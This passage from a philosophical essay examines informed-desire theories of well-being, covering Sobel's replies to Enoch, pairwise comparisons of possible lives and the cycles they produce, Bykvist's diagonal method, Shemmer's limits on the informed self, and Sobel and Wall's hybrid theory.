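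Sobel replied with the example of an ice cream taste test. Careful testers make sure that people are equally hungry for each sample, and they vary the order of the flavours. They don't need a view about which flavour ought to win, and could even run the test double-blind. The precautions help the taster get an accurate impression of each flavour, but her preference doesn't have to match anything.

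Similarly, the idealized chooser's information covers what an option would be like as part of her life and doesn't include whether the option would be good for her. Sobel added that the bride wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, so in a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would get.

This seems to me a good answer to the watch example.

It explains why a subjectivist can ignore the bride's desire without first deciding that the marriage is bad for her. It applies less well to the man who has never tried pineapple, since he has no desire to correct and information would have to give him a new one. Enoch thought that desires nobody has would break the link between a person and her good that made subjectivism attractive. Sobel answered that people don't find such desires alien. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream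 merely because he hasn't yet discovered that he likes it. Actual desires can be alien too, as when someone has a craving she wishes she didn't have.

Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, where he again questioned theories that give some of our responses a privileged role. He had already made an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel pointed out that many leading subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, had offered their accounts as such revisions.

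### The cost of the reply

Sobel's defence makes his 1994 argument more important. He held that the purpose of informing the chooser is to give her an accurate forecast of her options, and that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't do so. In a footnote, he accepted that the account would suffer if nobody could explain how a chooser might have such a forecast of all her options.

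Taken together, the two articles suggest an uncomfortable argument:

1. Informed desires have a better claim than actual desires because they rest on an accurate forecast.
2. For some lives, no chooser can have an accurate forecast.
3. So when those lives are among the options, this reason for preferring informed desires is missing.

The conclusion leaves informed choices between restaurants alone. It bites on choices such as whether to enter a monastery, where Enoch's question comes back.

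A subjectivist could also defend informed desires in the spirit of David Hume, by saying that reason discovers facts and that a person who forms her desires in light of more facts is more rational. This defense would depend less on a perfect forecast, since someone can become more rational by learning more even if she can't learn everything. Sobel set it aside because Williams and Lewis, who didn't require the chooser to know every truth, seemed to have something else in mind.

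### Comparing lives two at a time

Sobel returned to the 1994 argument in the postscript to *From Valuing to Value*. According to Bramble, he was no longer sure that subjectivism requires anyone to hold so much experience in one mind. He thought it might be enough for choosers to compare possible futures two at a time, leaving some pairs uncompared. He had mentioned this kind of solution in a footnote in 1994 but thought it less promising then.

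A chooser who has lived two lives has far less to remember than one who has lived hundreds, and is less likely to go mad. But remembering even one earlier life could keep her from experiencing a first kiss as her first. She would still need the amnesia procedure and have to recall each life from an outlook she didn't have while living it.

The verdicts also have to fit together. Suppose a woman could become a pianist, a village doctor or a nun, and that a different informed version of her judges each pair:

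| Lives the chooser has lived | Life she prefers |
|---|---|
| Pianist and doctor | Pianist |
| Doctor and nun | Doctor |
| Nun and pianist | Nun |

The first chooser values music more than being needed by her patients. The second has never known a life of music, and values being needed more than the quiet of the convent. The third has known that quiet, and a career of concerts now strikes her as mostly nerves and vanity. Each is consistent, but together they rank the pianist's life above the doctor's, the doctor's above the nun's, and the nun's above the pianist's.

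Campbell's scoring rule would produce a three-way tie. The theorist can break the circle by leaving out one comparison, but the result depends on which one. Leaving out the third puts the pianist's life first and the nun's last, leaving out the first puts the doctor's life first and the pianist's last, and leaving out the second puts the nun's life first. Someone who had lived all three lives might be able to rank them, but pairwise comparison was supposed to avoid the need for such a person.

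The method is more promising for similar lives, because the chooser's outlook changes less between them. A theorist might connect the pianist's life to the nun's through a long series of small changes, but different routes between the two could give different results. Bramble doubted that pairwise comparisons could produce even a reasonably detailed ranking, and wanted to know why Sobel had become more optimistic.

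A circle can also arise when the choosers have the same information. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, described a person whose preferences depend on which of three lives she leads:

| Life she leads | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Life 1 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Life 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Life 3 | 2, 3, 1 |

It seems safe to say that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led. She would prefer life 1 to life 2 whether she led life 1 or life 2, so life 1 is better. By the same rule, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1. In each case, the self who leads the remaining life has the opposite preference, but the rule doesn't count it.

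### Judging a life from within

In the postscript, Sobel also suggested doing without comparisons between lives. A theorist could work out how far a single life satisfies the person's preferences and "come up with a number such as 74 percent satisfied", as Bramble quotes him. Sobel called theories that assess a life in this way isolatable. Consequentialists could use such a theory to get a number for each person, but they would still have to show that 74 percent means the same for Ann as for Bob.

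A percentage leaves out how much a person wants. Someone who satisfies 74 of a hundred equally strong desires scores 74 percent. Someone who satisfies three of four equally strong desires scores 75 percent, but it is hard to believe that wanting so little makes him better off. The measure can also miss the benefit of new pleasures. If the man who has never tried pineapple already has everything he wants, and then tries some and loves it, he gains a desire and a satisfaction, but his score stays at 100 percent.

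Counting satisfied desires instead would give him credit for the pineapple, but it would also imply that people could improve their lives by acquiring desires that are easy to satisfy, such as Bykvist's example of wanting not to have a headache. Bykvist therefore counts only what a person positively favours, and most people are neutral about not having a headache.

Bramble raised a different objection, asking how a person's preferences about her own life could have authority if she knew little about the other lives she might have led. A woman whose family kept her from school may be content with her life partly because she has no idea what studying would have been like.

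Sobel's 2009 argument suggests a partial reply. It requires an accurate understanding of the option, and a person living a life is well placed to understand that life. But some attitudes towards a life depend on beliefs about the alternatives. If a doctor is content because she wrongly believes she would have failed as a musician, living as a doctor won't correct her mistake.

In a chapter on reasons for action, Sobel also considered counting only "now-for-now" desires, which are about what is happening while one has them. Without this restriction, an adult might have a reason to drive a fire truck because he wanted to as a child. Applied to well-being, the restriction would handle the bride's case without an informed chooser, because she wants the marriage beforehand but not once she is in it. Bramble observed that this brings Sobel close to the philosopher Chris Heathwood, and wished Sobel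 had explained where they disagree.

### Bykvist's diagonal

Bykvist worked out a theory of this kind in more detail. One of his examples is a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Another is a man who will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Neither man has a stable preference that could settle which life is better for him.

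More information would help only sometimes. If the bachelor wants to marry only on the condition that he will still want to be married afterwards, learning that he won't will end his desire. But if he thinks marriage is sacred, he may want it even for a future when he no longer cares about it.

Bykvist's solution is clearest in a case where both possible selves have the same preference. Positive numbers mean that a person favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and zero that she is neutral:

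| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, but she would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it and glad of life 2 while leading it. Bykvist concludes that life 2 is better for her. He compares only the numbers on the diagonal, 0 and 6, because he thinks it is irrelevant how someone would feel about a life she never leads.

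This theory doesn't require anyone to know two lives from the inside, so the problems about memory don't arise. It does need a way to compare the strength of attitudes between possible selves, a problem much like the missing common unit for Ann at 22 and Ann at 60. Bykvist replied that people make such comparisons all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Even without a common unit, he could say that a life someone favours is better for her than one she would dislike.

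To keep things simple, he also assumed that a person's attitude to her life never changes while she leads it. Ann's does change, so her younger and older selves could still disagree about their life. He also assumed that the attitudes were already rational and autonomous. Without a condition like this, a life of contented heroin addiction might score very well.

Comparing lives along the diagonal preserves subjectivism but gives up Mill's test. Both selves in the table prefer life 1, and better information need not change that, yet Bykvist counts life 2 as better. A theorist who agrees with him can answer Sobel's 1994 argument, but can no longer hold that informed preferences between lives determine a person's good.

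### Asking for less information

Other philosophers keep the link between desire and well-being but require less knowledge. Mark Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999) defends the view that actual desires are enough. Sobel discussed a related proposal by Donald Hubin, who relies on what people actually want for its own sake. If the bride is disappointed, that is a sign she never wanted this marriage for its own sake. Perhaps she wanted a happy marriage and was wrong about how to get one.

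Sobel allowed that Hubin's approach might fit our judgments about particular cases as well as informed desires do. It needs no idealized chooser, so the 1994 argument doesn't apply to it. But the approach is less convincing when an experience gives someone a new concern. For example, a man who never cared about children and comes to adore his daughter may not have wanted anything of the kind beforehand.

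Norlin suggested letting the chooser know only what the person is capable of knowing. He thought the choice between full and limited information was mostly a matter of detail for someone who accepts that what is good can differ from person to person. On Sobel's 2009 view, this choice matters a good deal, because a chooser who has learned all she can about monastic life may still imagine it wrongly, and she will then desire the life as she imagines it.

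Shemmer limited what the informed self may want on the actual person's behalf. The informed self must be able to justify each want to him, or to someone he could reasonably trust, using his own aims and publicly available facts. She can warn him that his glass contains petrol, since anyone could test it and he wants to stay alive. She can't recommend vanilla ice cream to someone who has only had chocolate merely because she loved it. The taste caused her liking, which doesn't show that vanilla would serve any aim he already has. Shemmer also refused to appeal to a general desire for pleasure, because desire theorists are supposed to explain what pleasure and well-being are.

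As Shemmer said, this version avoids Sobel's and Rosati's objection, because the informed self uses no knowledge that only experience could give. But that knowledge was the main reason for consulting an informed self. Shemmer described a man who wants to see an action film, goes to a good Bond film and spends it wishing he had chosen a drama. Most people would say that the drama would have been better for him, yet no public information would have justified wanting it beforehand. Shemmer accepted that his version conflicts with ordinary judgments here, and concluded that we must give up either the theory or the judgments.

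### Sobel's work with Steven Wall

According to Sobel's CV, he has written most of his papers on well-being since 2021 with the philosopher Steven Wall, and the two are working on a book called *Value and Attitudes*. They defend a hybrid theory, on which some things are good for people whatever their attitudes, and other things are good for people who favour them because they favour them. They assume the first part, so their papers do not argue against pure subjectivism.

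Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, argue that a theory has a subjective element if it allows "warrantless" attitudes to make things good for a person. These are attitudes that nothing valuable in their object calls for, such as a liking for vanilla. This criterion classifies theories but doesn't settle how much a person must know before her attitudes count.

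A hybrid theory relies less on informed desires. In *Hybrid Goods*, Wall and Sobel (2025) treat friendship as a good whose value may come partly from its own features and partly from a person's attitude to it. If so, friendship could be good for Ann to some extent even if nobody could tell her in advance what it would be like.

Attitudes may still matter a great deal when neither of two worthwhile lives is better in itself. Bykvist had pointed out that changing preferences are a problem for theories that use preferences as tie-breakers. If philosophy in Oxford and folk music in Sweden are equally worthwhile, and a philosopher would come to prefer whichever he chose, a hybrid theorist still has to decide which of the philosopher's preferences should break the tie.
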